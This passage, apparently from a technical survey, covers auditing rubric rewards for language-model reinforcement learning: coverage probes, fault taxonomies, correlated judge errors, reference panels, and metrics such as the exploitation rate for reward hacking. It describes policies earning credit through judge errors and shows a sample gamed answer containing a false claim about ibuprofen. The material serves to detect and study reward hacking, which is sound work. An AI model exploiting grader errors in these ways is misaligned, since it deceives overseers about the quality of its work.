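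The matching is also uncertain. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the candidates and judged whether they matched the experts' criteria, and no person validated its decisions. Ten greedy picks covered 0.445 of about 62 expert criteria per task, or nearly 28, so the model matched each pick to almost three expert criteria on average. This suggests that it accepted loose matches, although the experts' criteria may instead overlap heavily. Anyone computing recall this way should have a person check a sample of the matches, starting with candidates that match several expert criteria.

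The team's ablations (comparisons with parts of the method added or removed) can help repair a rubric with gaps. Adding a new way of searching, such as going through the contracts provision by provision or following one company's name across documents, raised recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 points from generating more criteria along existing lines.

### Step 3: write answers that expose gaps

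The first two steps compare the rubric with other lists. A developer can also try to write a poor answer that the rubric scores highly. Tkachenko and colleagues automate this in two ways:

- In negative probing, a model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion.
- In completeness probing, a model writes a good answer that meets every criterion.

In both cases, a separate reviewer model sees only the prompt and the answer, and lists what is wrong or missing. Another model call turns the valid objections that the rubric doesn't already cover into new criteria. The reviewer must not see the rubric, because it might treat the existing criteria as the definition of a good answer and miss what they leave out.

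For the ibuprofen rubric, a negative probe might read: "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure, but taking it with food cancels this out. Paracetamol is another option. The most you can take is 1,200 mg a day. You could check with a pharmacist." This answer meets all four criteria and earns a reward of 1.0. A competent reviewer should object that the claim about food is false and that the patient still doesn't know whether to take the tablets. A completeness probe would be accurate and clear, but the reviewer could still object that it doesn't mention the kidney damage ibuprofen can cause when taken with some blood-pressure medicines. The first step could not have found the false claim or the kidney risk, because the prompt mentions neither.

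Turning an objection into a criterion involves a trade-off between coverage and reliable grading. A narrow criterion, such as "Does not claim that food cancels ibuprofen's effect on blood pressure", is easy to grade but leaves most of the coverage gap open, because the policy can make a different false claim. "Makes no false claim about ibuprofen" covers all such claims, but the judge may make errors because it has to rely on its own knowledge of the facts, as in *Rubricon*, where it sees only the answer and one criterion at a time.

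The published instructions tell the reviewer to ignore style, tone and formatting, and to report what the answer should have included. This works well for finding missing facts but less well for finding padding, flattery or false statements, so developers who worry about those should explicitly ask the reviewer to look for them.

*From Structure to Validity* describes a more controlled probe. It edits an answer to break chosen criteria in an expert rubric, for example by deleting a warning or altering a fact, then regrades the answer against the whole rubric. It keeps the edited answer only if the grades on the targeted criteria change and all others stay the same. A developer can then grade the original and edited answers with the rubric under audit. If no edit targeting a particular behaviour changes the reward, the audited rubric probably does not cover that behaviour. However, these edits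 can only target behaviours that the expert rubric lists.

Completeness probing also previews the later stages of training, when many answers may meet every criterion. Tkachenko and colleagues use the term headroom for a rubric's ability to keep registering meaningful differences as models improve. Objections to an answer with full marks show where the rubric lacks headroom. But the probes may not cover the subtler flaws of a model stronger than the one that writes and reviews them, and the team acknowledges that its rubrics may stop distinguishing the quality of answers from models more advanced than those it tested.

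### Step 4: compare a stronger and a weaker model

The last step checks each criterion against answers from two models of clearly different ability. The strong–weak edge of a criterion c is the difference in how often they meet it:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

Tkachenko and colleagues used five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each prompt, and had the judge grade each answer three times on each criterion. They removed criteria with an edge below −0.10.

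A negative edge means the weaker model meets the criterion more often, which suggests the criterion favours something other than quality. In one of their examples, a user's friend has a swollen throat and trouble breathing after eating peanuts. An automatically added criterion penalised answers that stated with certainty whether this was anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost credit for saying outright that it was, while Gemini 2.5 Flash said it could be. Gemini's answer scored higher under the new criteria, although Claude's scored higher under the physicians' rubric (0.338 against 0.208). Pruning removed the criterion as misaligned, and this and other deletions restored the physicians' order.

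A negative edge can also mislead. Suppose the weaker model ends all three of its answers about ibuprofen with advice to ask a pharmacist, while the stronger model does so in three of five. Criterion C then has an edge of 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. If the advice is a reflexive disclaimer, removing the criterion makes sense. But if this patient needs a pharmacist to check the tablets, the stronger model is omitting necessary advice in two of its five answers, and the criterion is needed to correct that in training. The edge is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the answers to tell them apart.

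With so few answers, the edge can also fall below the −0.10 cut-off by chance. If one of the stronger model's five answers fails and everything else passes, the edge is −0.2. If both models meet a criterion 80% of the time, their answers are independent and the judge makes no mistakes, the estimated edge will still fall below the cut-off in about 37% of cases. Judge errors add to the noise. In another example, the judge failed an answer on a criterion that began "If the response mentions essential medicine status", although the answer never mentioned that status.

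A positive edge does not prove quality either, because stronger models also tend to differ in length, formatting and confidence. An edge of zero may only mean that neither model currently makes the mistake the criterion covers. *Rubricon* removes many of these zero-edge criteria through a separate check for criteria that an evasive answer could pass. In the peanut example, it deleted a criterion against advice that could increase the danger, such as encouraging the friend to walk or run. *Rubricon* treats such flaws as unlikely in future answers. This assumption is reasonable when ranking existing models but riskier in reinforcement learning, because training can push the policy towards faults that no sample answer contained. Developers who prune a rubric for training should keep criteria against serious harm even if every sample answer meets them.

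### Whether the repairs help

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the whole procedure in two ways. First, they scored answers from eight models, some newer than those used to build the rubrics, with both the generated and the expert rubric. For each prompt, they computed the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Averaged over four benchmarks, the correlation was 0.364 for the initial drafts, 0.408 after one round of additions and pruning, and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. In the first round, negative probing brought the largest gain, from 0.362 to 0.388. Combining all the criteria from five drafts produced about 103 criteria per prompt, compared with 32 in the final rubrics, but reached a correlation of only 0.402, so a longer list isn't necessarily better. On a fifth benchmark, based on human preferences, the advantage over the next-best method was half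 a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

Second, *Rubricon* trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with its own rubrics and once with those of the best competitor. On 500 other prompts, graded against physicians' rubrics, the policies scored 73.9% and 70.8% respectively. The judge that graded them had also supplied the training reward, but two other judges favoured *Rubricon*'s policy too, by 2.7 and 3.5 points. With only one trained policy per method, the comparison doesn't account for variation between training runs. It also can't detect changes in behaviour that the physicians' rubrics don't cover.

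### A vocabulary for rubric faults

An audit may turn up faults other than omissions, and a shared set of names helps a team decide on repairs. The Rubric Failure Mode Taxonomy (RIFT) began with eight faults, which Qi, Dickens and colleagues, in *RIFT*, derived by annotating rubrics from five benchmarks until no new kinds appeared. Human annotators agreed on 87% of labels, with an average kappa of 0.64. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, revised the list to nine:

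| Fault | Meaning | Example for the ibuprofen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Vague standard | "Explains the risk well" |
| Ungrounded verification | Needs a fact that the criterion doesn't supply | "States the maximum dose", with no figure |
| Non-atomic | Several requirements in one | "Names the risk and an alternative" |
| Missing criteria | Omits a checkable requirement | Nothing checks for a yes or no |
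| Misaligned | Grades the wrong thing | "Explains how ibuprofen was discovered" |
| Rigid | Stricter than the prompt justifies | "Recommends paracetamol and nothing else" |
| Redundant | Grades one requirement twice | "Suggests a pharmacist" and "suggests professional advice" |
| Hackable | Allows high scores without better answers | "Lists at least ten risks" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives too much weight to what matters less | Weight 3 for the dose, 1 for the risk |

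The ungrounded example is criterion D itself, which an answer might pass with the wrong dose.

Aich and colleagues then tested whether software could diagnose these faults. They introduced faults into 60 expert rubrics to make 720 damaged versions, and measured 17 properties of each, such as the number of criteria and their relevance to the task. A simple classifier identified which of eight faults they had introduced with 75.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for a language model that read the rubric. The comparison favours the classifier because it used the change in each property from the undamaged rubric, and the language model was not given that rubric. A developer auditing a new rubric has no undamaged version to compare it with. This matters most for missing criteria, whose main sign was a drop in the number of criteria. The team notes that diagnosing other rubrics would require norms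 from many rubrics.

In 10 of 48 expert rubrics, the weights also gave more credit for less essential requirements. GPT-5.5 judged how essential each requirement was by playing a panel of five expert personas, so real experts need to confirm this result.

Criteria that combine several requirements can hide coverage gaps. If a criterion requires "at least one of" several things, an answer that includes one gets full credit, and including the others adds nothing. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria in HealthBench Professional into separate items and regraded the same answers. Scores on the affected conversations fell by 8 to 16 points, depending on the judge. When they split all the combined criteria, including those that required "all of" several things, the ranking of six models didn't change. The unchanged ranking is only partly reassuring for training, because GRPO compares one policy's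 answers to the same prompt, and those may differ less than answers from different models.

### A coverage score for each quality

When the reward comes from a reward model, there are no criteria to read. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, offers a distortion score inspired by the index of Wang and Huang. The developer lists the qualities that matter and writes pairs of answers that differ in one of them. For each pair i, Δ_i is the better answer's reward minus the worse one's. The library rescales these differences, combines the pairs that test the same quality d, and compares each quality with the best-covered one:

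$$c_i = \frac{\Delta_i - \Delta_{\min}}{\Delta_{\max} - \Delta_{\min}}, \qquad C(d) = 1 - \prod_{i \text{ tests } d} (1 - c_i), \qquad D(d) = 1 - \frac{C(d)}{\max_{d'} C(d')}$$

A score of 0 marks the best-covered quality and 1 the worst-covered. Wang and Huang's index runs in the opposite direction and is lowest for unscored qualities.

The ibuprofen rubric can stand in for a reward model because its rewards are easy to calculate. The weights of A to D are 3, 2, 2 and 1. Start with an answer that meets all four criteria and damage one quality at a time:

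| Damage to the answer | Reward lost, Δ | D from the first four pairs | D from all five pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the risk | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Omits the alternative | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Omits the pharmacist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Omits the maximum dose | 0.125 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Adds a false claim | 0 | not tested | 1 |

With all five pairs, the score correctly singles out false claims. But with only the first four, the maximum dose scores 1, as if the rubric ignored it, because the rescaling sets the smallest difference to zero. The score also depends on how many pairs test a quality. Adding a second pair about alternatives with the same difference would lower the score for alternatives from 0.33 to 0.11, although the reward hasn't changed. A quality that no pair tests scores 1 even if the reward model handles it perfectly.

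The raw differences avoid these problems, since a difference near zero means the reward ignores the change. It is better to report them alongside the score or instead of it. Nadaf has not yet tested whether the score predicts which qualities get worse in training, and proposes doing so by leaving one quality out of a reward model's training.

### Omissions that the lists share

All of these methods measure coverage against a list from the prompt, an expert, a reviewer or the developer. If that list omits the same thing as the reward, the audit misses the omission. Longer lists help, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLAC* that no list can be complete for complex tasks. A program, for example, has too many possible inputs for anyone to write a test for each. They instead train a second model to examine each answer and propose a criterion that the answer is likely to fail, which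 an external tool then checks. This removes the need for a fixed list, but it only catches faults that the second model can propose and the tool can verify.

Using a second method to write the list also protects less than it seems to, because both methods can miss the same criteria. On two tasks, Karkehabadi and colleagues compared their candidate pool with criteria from a single call to the same model. The pool missed 10.5% of the expert criteria and the single call missed 17.1%. If these omissions were unrelated, about 1.8% of the expert criteria would have been missing from both lists, but the actual figure was 6.6%, more than three times as many. Without the expert rubrics, the agreement between the two lists could easily have been mistaken for evidence that nothing was missing.

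## Building a reference score to judge the training reward by

An audit can show what a reward omits, but not how a policy will respond to that reward in training. To track the response, a developer needs a second score of the same answers that is more trustworthy than the training reward and isn't used in training. If the training reward keeps rising while this reference score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the training reward. The developer has to choose which graders to use for the reference score, how to combine their verdicts, which prompts to use, how often to measure, and how large a difference to take seriously.

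### The gold reward model

Human judgments are the obvious reference, but collecting them throughout a training run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy for the smaller models' scores. Because the gold model's scores defined "true" quality, they could measure it at any point by running the gold model.

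They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from its starting point, d:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \operatorname{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each of the new policy's answers, it takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become, and averages the results. The team studied reinforcement learning and also best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, the curves were

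$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where the constants α and β differ between the two methods. The α term describes the initial gain and the β term the loss that eventually overtakes it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/(2β), and the score is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test: the team chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

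Later work found similar curves with other references. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the reference, and the reinforcement-learning formula still fitted well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and training rewards from models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They derived a new formula that explains 97 to 99% of the variation.

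These experiments show what shape to expect, but a developer can't use them alone to predict where a new run will peak, because α and β have to be measured. The synthetic design also hides some failures. Gao and colleagues point out that it can't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want, because the gold model's labels are the standard. They also warn that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to transfer. If the gold model and the smaller model both overrate long answers, the policy can exploit this without causing the two scores to diverge.

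### Who gives the reference score

In rubric-based training, the usual reference is now a stronger judge, or several, grading the same answers against the same rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues used a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which come from three different developers. They also used the panel to choose their training judges. Each candidate graded answers that the untrained policy had written to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and the team compared its verdicts with the panel's majority:

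| Candidate judge | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, medicine | Wrong credit, science | Wrong rejection, medicine | Wrong rejection, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
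| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Raw agreement overstates how good a judge is when most verdicts are the same. The panel found that the untrained policy met about 29% of the medical criteria (by weight), so a judge that always answered "not met" would agree with the panel about 71% of the time. That is higher than Qwen3-30B-A3B's agreement rate and only 12 percentage points below GPT-4o-mini's.

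Macro-F1 guards against this. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", it combines precision (the share of the judge's uses of that verdict that are correct) with recall (the share of cases deserving that verdict that the judge identifies), then averages the two results. The judge that always returns "not met" would score about 42 out of 100. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1 to compare the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

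The experts' verdicts support the ranking of the two training judges, but they don't show that the panel's members grade better than GPT-OSS-120B. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts scored only 80.5 and 80.3. The panel's main advantage as a reference is that the policy never trained against it, so it couldn't learn the panel's particular errors. The experts also graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo under different rubrics, and the panel may do worse on answers from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to score well with a judge.

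A single strong judge is a cheaper alternative. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, and the team could afford it only because they used it to grade periodic samples instead of every training answer.

### Majority or unanimous verdicts

Three judges will sometimes disagree about a criterion, and the rule for settling this can change the score more than the training does. Suppose each judge wrongly rejects 10% of the criteria an answer meets and wrongly credits 10% of those it doesn't, and the judges err independently. If an answer really meets 40% of its criteria, the rules give:

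| Rule for giving credit | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly credits | Score (truth: 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| At least two of three agree | 2.8% | 2.8% | 41% |
| All three agree | 27.1% | 0.1% | 29% |
| Any one is enough | 0.1% | 27.1% | 56% |

Mahmoud and colleagues used the majority of three verdicts to select training judges but required all three to agree for the reference score. In medicine, the untrained policy's reference score was 24.6%. It was 29.2% on another sample of prompts, where they averaged the three verdicts instead.

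They also counted a credit from the training judge as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. When the panel splits on a criterion, the criterion therefore earns no credit in the reference score, but the training judge's credit for it isn't counted as wrong either. Requiring unanimity to give credit tends to exaggerate the gap between the training reward and the reference score, while requiring it to call a credit wrong tends to understate how much credit is wrong. A majority is the better default for following quality over time, and unanimous rejection is better for collecting clear examples of the judge's errors. Both can be computed from the same verdicts.

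### Errors that judges share

The table's small error rates for majority voting depend on independent errors, and using judges from different developers does not secure that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known preference. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth is

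$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Sharing a developer made little difference: on this test, three Gemini models were about as correlated with one another as frontier models from different developers were.

If two judges are each wrong on a fraction p of the verdicts and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.56, that is 6.0%, compared with 1% for independent judges. The majority of a three-judge panel is wrong whenever two of the judges are wrong, so its error rate is at least 6.0%, more than double the 2.8% in the table.

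Other studies point the same way:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, with 100 human labels for each item. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Weighted votes and other ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the shortfall.
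- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

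None of these studies tested criterion-by-criterion grading. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer keys, which accurate judges would all appear to get wrong. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by corrupting labels at random and found little effect, but they used weaker judges. Frontier judges make few errors, so bad labels could account for a larger share of them. Still, the results from such different tasks make it unsafe to treat a panel's members as independent. In medicine and science, the panel's unanimous verdicts matched the experts' verdicts no better than its individual members did, which is consistent with this.

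Adding weaker judges is only a partial remedy. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier and small open-weight models had a correlation of just 0.07, and a mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. But the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

Errors that the panel shares with the training judge matter even more for measuring reward hacking. If both accept a vague hint as an alternative to ibuprofen, a policy that learns to give vague hints will raise the training reward and the reference score together. This could make a strong training judge look safer than it is. GPT-OSS-120B agrees with the panel on 92% of verdicts, and some of that agreement may come from shared mistakes.

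### Which prompts, and how often

The policy should not have trained on the prompts, which should stay the same throughout the run so that differences between checkpoints don't come from easier or harder questions. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 test prompts per field, from the same collections as the training prompts. The training judge and the panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between the two scores came from the judges.

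Yang and colleagues instead measured the reference score on prompts from other collections. For the medical run, they used the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. This tests whether what the policy has learned carries over to new prompts, but it makes a falling reference score harder to interpret, because the policy may have specialised in the training prompts. The team therefore had the training judge grade the new answers too. If the training judge's score rises while the reference score falls on the same answers, specialisation alone can't explain the drop.

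HealthBench also provides a check on the training rubrics, because physicians wrote its criteria independently of the training data. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical runs on 1,000 of its prompts every 50 steps. With the weak training judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%. They report that the weak run lost 25% of its earlier gain, but their scores imply about 19%. This supports the panel's verdict that the weak run got worse. The evidence isn't fully independent, however, because the grader was GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer as both training judges.

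The interval between measurements limits how precisely a developer can locate a peak. Mahmoud and colleagues measured every 25 steps and Yang and colleagues every 20. Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when training had no penalty for drift. The distance d is the square root of that divergence, so it grows roughly in proportion to the steps, and measurements taken at equal intervals are spaced roughly evenly along their curves.

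The cost of frequent measurement is modest. One of the medical runs made five passes through 12,519 prompts with 16 answers per prompt, which takes about a million calls to the training judge. A panel of three judges that grades 300 answers at each of 20 checkpoints needs 18,000 calls. Even if each panel call costs 20 times as much as a call to the training judge, the panel adds about a third to the cost of grading.

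Developers often use the reference score to pick the best checkpoint. The highest of several noisy scores is usually an overestimate, so the chosen checkpoint is worth grading again on a separate set of prompts.

### Correcting for known errors

If a judge's error rates are known, it is possible to estimate the true share of criteria met, p, from the share the judge credits, q. Let a be the fraction of unmet criteria that the judge wrongly credits, and b the fraction of met criteria that it wrongly rejects. Then

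$$q = p\,(1-b) + (1-p)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{q - a}{1 - a - b}$$

The error figures in the table of candidate judges can't go into this formula directly, because they are shares of all verdicts. (In each field, a judge's agreement, wrong credit and wrong rejection add up to 100%, apart from rounding.) To convert them, we need the share of criteria that the answers really met, which was about 29.2% for the untrained policy in medicine. That figure comes from a different sample of prompts, so the result is approximate. For GPT-4o-mini:

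$$a = \frac{10.3}{100 - 29.2} = 14.5\%, \qquad b = \frac{6.8}{29.2} = 23.3\%$$

Suppose GPT-4o-mini credits 45% of the criteria at a later checkpoint. The corrected estimate is (0.45 − 0.145)/(1 − 0.145 − 0.233), or 49%, so the judge is slightly too strict here. Skipping the conversion would give 42% and make the judge look too generous. The correction also multiplies sampling error by 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.6 in this case.

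A greater danger is that these error rates come from answers written before training, and reward hacking means making the judge's errors more frequent. If the policy has learned to earn false credit, so that a has risen from 14.5% to 30%, the same 45% corresponds to a true share of only 32%. A developer using the old rates would conclude that the policy improved by 20 points when it improved by 3. The developer therefore has to re-estimate the rates on answers from the checkpoint being evaluated. The same formula can correct the reference score itself, with human verdicts as the standard.

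The formula also implies that two curves can move apart without any hacking, because fixed error rates flatten a curve as well as shift it. If true quality rises by 30 points, a training judge with a + b = 0.1 will show a rise of 27 and a reference judge with a + b = 0.3 a rise of 21, so the gap widens by 6 points. This matters for Yang and colleagues, who interpret the divergence over time but never the size of the gap, on the grounds that a fixed bias would shift a curve without bending it. A falling reference score is stronger evidence of hacking, because fixed errors can't turn an improvement into a decline as long as a + b is below 1 and the error rates are the same for all criteria. Errors that change with the policy can, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a reference judge might become less accurate as answers grow longer.

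### How many prompts, and how many runs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference of 5 points between two checkpoints that answer the same prompts. The calculation starts from the differences between the two scores, one for each prompt, and their standard deviation, s. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts must be about

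$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

If s is 25 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes n = 7.84 × 625 / 25, or about 200 prompts. That value of s is plausible, and the developer can replace it with an estimate from a small pilot. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,230 prompts. If the checkpoints were compared on two different sets of prompts, and scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 390 prompts in each set. With 300 common prompts, the smallest difference the developer can reliably detect is about 4 points.

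Under the same assumption, the standard error for HealthBench's 1,000 prompts is 0.8 points. The weak run's 1.5-point decline from its peak is a little under two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive, particularly because the peak is the highest of ten measurements. The final 3.9-point difference between the weak and strong runs is much clearer.

These calculations count each prompt, not each verdict, as one observation. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria each, so three judges produce more than 23,000 verdicts on 300 answers, but verdicts on the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. Using ten judges and samples of 100 pairs of answers, Hossain and colleagues found a significant result in 79% of samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark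 articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Training runs with different random seeds end up with somewhat different scores, and adding more prompts can't remove this uncertainty. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once per setting and computed their error bars by resampling the 300 prompts, which leaves this variation out. Yang and colleagues also trained only once per setting.

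Error bars over prompts are enough to judge whether one particular run declined after step 200. But a claim that weak judges cause such declines covers all the runs the developer might have trained, so its error bars also need to include variation between runs. Suppose final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of about 4.2 points from training and 1.4 from a sample of 300 prompts, or 4.5 together. A 5-point difference would look decisive with error bars over prompts alone, but it is barely more than one combined standard error. Detecting it reliably would take about six runs per setting, even with unlimited prompts.

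### When people have to grade

Model judges can't reveal an error they all share, so at some point people have to check the reference score. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. They recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against known answers. For a training run, that means having experts grade the policy's answers from the start, the apparent peak and the end of training, without telling them which stage each answer came from.

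The samples can be fairly small. Estimating a wrong-credit rate of about 15% to within 5 points takes about 200 criteria that the experts consider unmet. If 70% of criteria are unmet, that is 280 expert verdicts per checkpoint, preferably each on a different answer. Estimating the wrong-rejection rate takes more verdicts because fewer criteria are met. Experts also disagree with one another, and the panel's scores of about 80 are in the range of agreement between human graders. Two experts should therefore grade each criterion and settle their differences.

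Human grading is most needed when the training reward and the reference score rise together, because the policy may be improving or may be exploiting an error that both judges share, and only an outside check can tell which. It is also needed when the policy is as capable as the judges. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. Even experts grading with the rubric can't show whether it omits something important. Checking for that requires comparing whole answers without the rubric.

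## Measuring how much reward comes from the judge's errors

A developer can use a reference score to estimate how much of the training reward the judge gives in error. The simplest estimate is the difference between the training reward and the reference score. More specific measures count the criteria on which the judges disagree, or look only at credit that the policy has recently gained.

An invented example shows how these measures differ. At step 100, the policy answers the ibuprofen question with "It depends. Check that it's safe for you first." At step 125, it writes "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure. There are other options for pain. Don't take more than the packet says. Check that it's safe for you first." The judges give these verdicts:

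| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept, step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: risk of raised blood pressure | 3 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| B: alternative | 2 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| C: pharmacist or doctor | 2 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| D: maximum dose | 1 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |

### The gap and the overclaim fraction

The reward–reference gap is the training reward minus the reference score, averaged over prompts. Let g_k be 1 if the training judge credits criterion k, and h_k be 1 if the reference does. For one answer,

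$$\text{Gap} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(g_k - h_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

At step 125 the training reward is 1.0. If the reference requires all three panel members to agree, only A earns credit, so the reference score is 3/8 = 0.375 and the gap is 0.625. At step 100 the gap is 0.25, assuming the panel also rejected C then.

A test of whether reward gains depend on the judge must have the original judge and a second judge grade the same answers. Rao and Callison-Burch checked this after training a model on a rubric reward, but they had a different judge grade new answers from the starting model and the step-25 checkpoint. They call the result inconclusive because both the answers and the judge had changed.

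The gap can also hide errors that cancel. If the training judge wrongly credited B and D but wrongly rejected A, the gap would be zero, since 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. Yang and colleagues therefore also track the overclaim fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge credits and the reference rejects:

$$\text{Overclaim} = \frac{\text{number of criteria with } g_k = 1 \text{ and } h_k = 0}{\text{number of criteria}}$$

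In the example it is 3/4, or 75%. The underclaim fraction counts the opposite disagreement, and with equal weights the gap between the judges is overclaim minus underclaim. In one of the team's medical runs, the training judge credited 87.7% of criteria at step 600 and the reference judge credited 48.7%. The 39.0-point gap was 41.5% overclaim minus 2.5% underclaim, so nearly all the disagreements favoured the policy.

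The overclaim fraction can rise because the judge credits more criteria, even if the same share of its credits is wrong. It therefore helps to also divide the overclaims by the number of credited criteria. In that medical run, the reference judge rejected 41.5/87.7, or 47%, of the credits.

### The exploitation rate

Some wrong credit was there before training. In the example, the judge already gave credit for C at step 100. Mahmoud and colleagues leave such credit out, and ask what share of the policy's newly gained credit the panel rejects. Let N_k be 1 if the training judge credits criterion k at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. Let J_k be 1 if every panel member rejects it now. The exploitation rate is

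$$\text{Exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

where the sums run over the criteria of all evaluation prompts. In the example, A, B and D are newly credited and have a combined weight of 6. The whole panel rejects only B, with weight 2, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. D counts in the denominator but not in the numerator because the panel is split. Counting majority rejections instead would give 3/6, or 50%.

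All the weights in the team's data were positive. For a rubric that lists faults, "credited" has to mean that the judge found the fault absent.

### The rate in four training runs

Mahmoud and colleagues computed the rate every 25 steps for the four runs introduced earlier. The prompts came from public collections of medical and science questions, and the rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically written rubrics. The science runs used 19,806 training prompts, more than 1.5 times as many as the medical runs.

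| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

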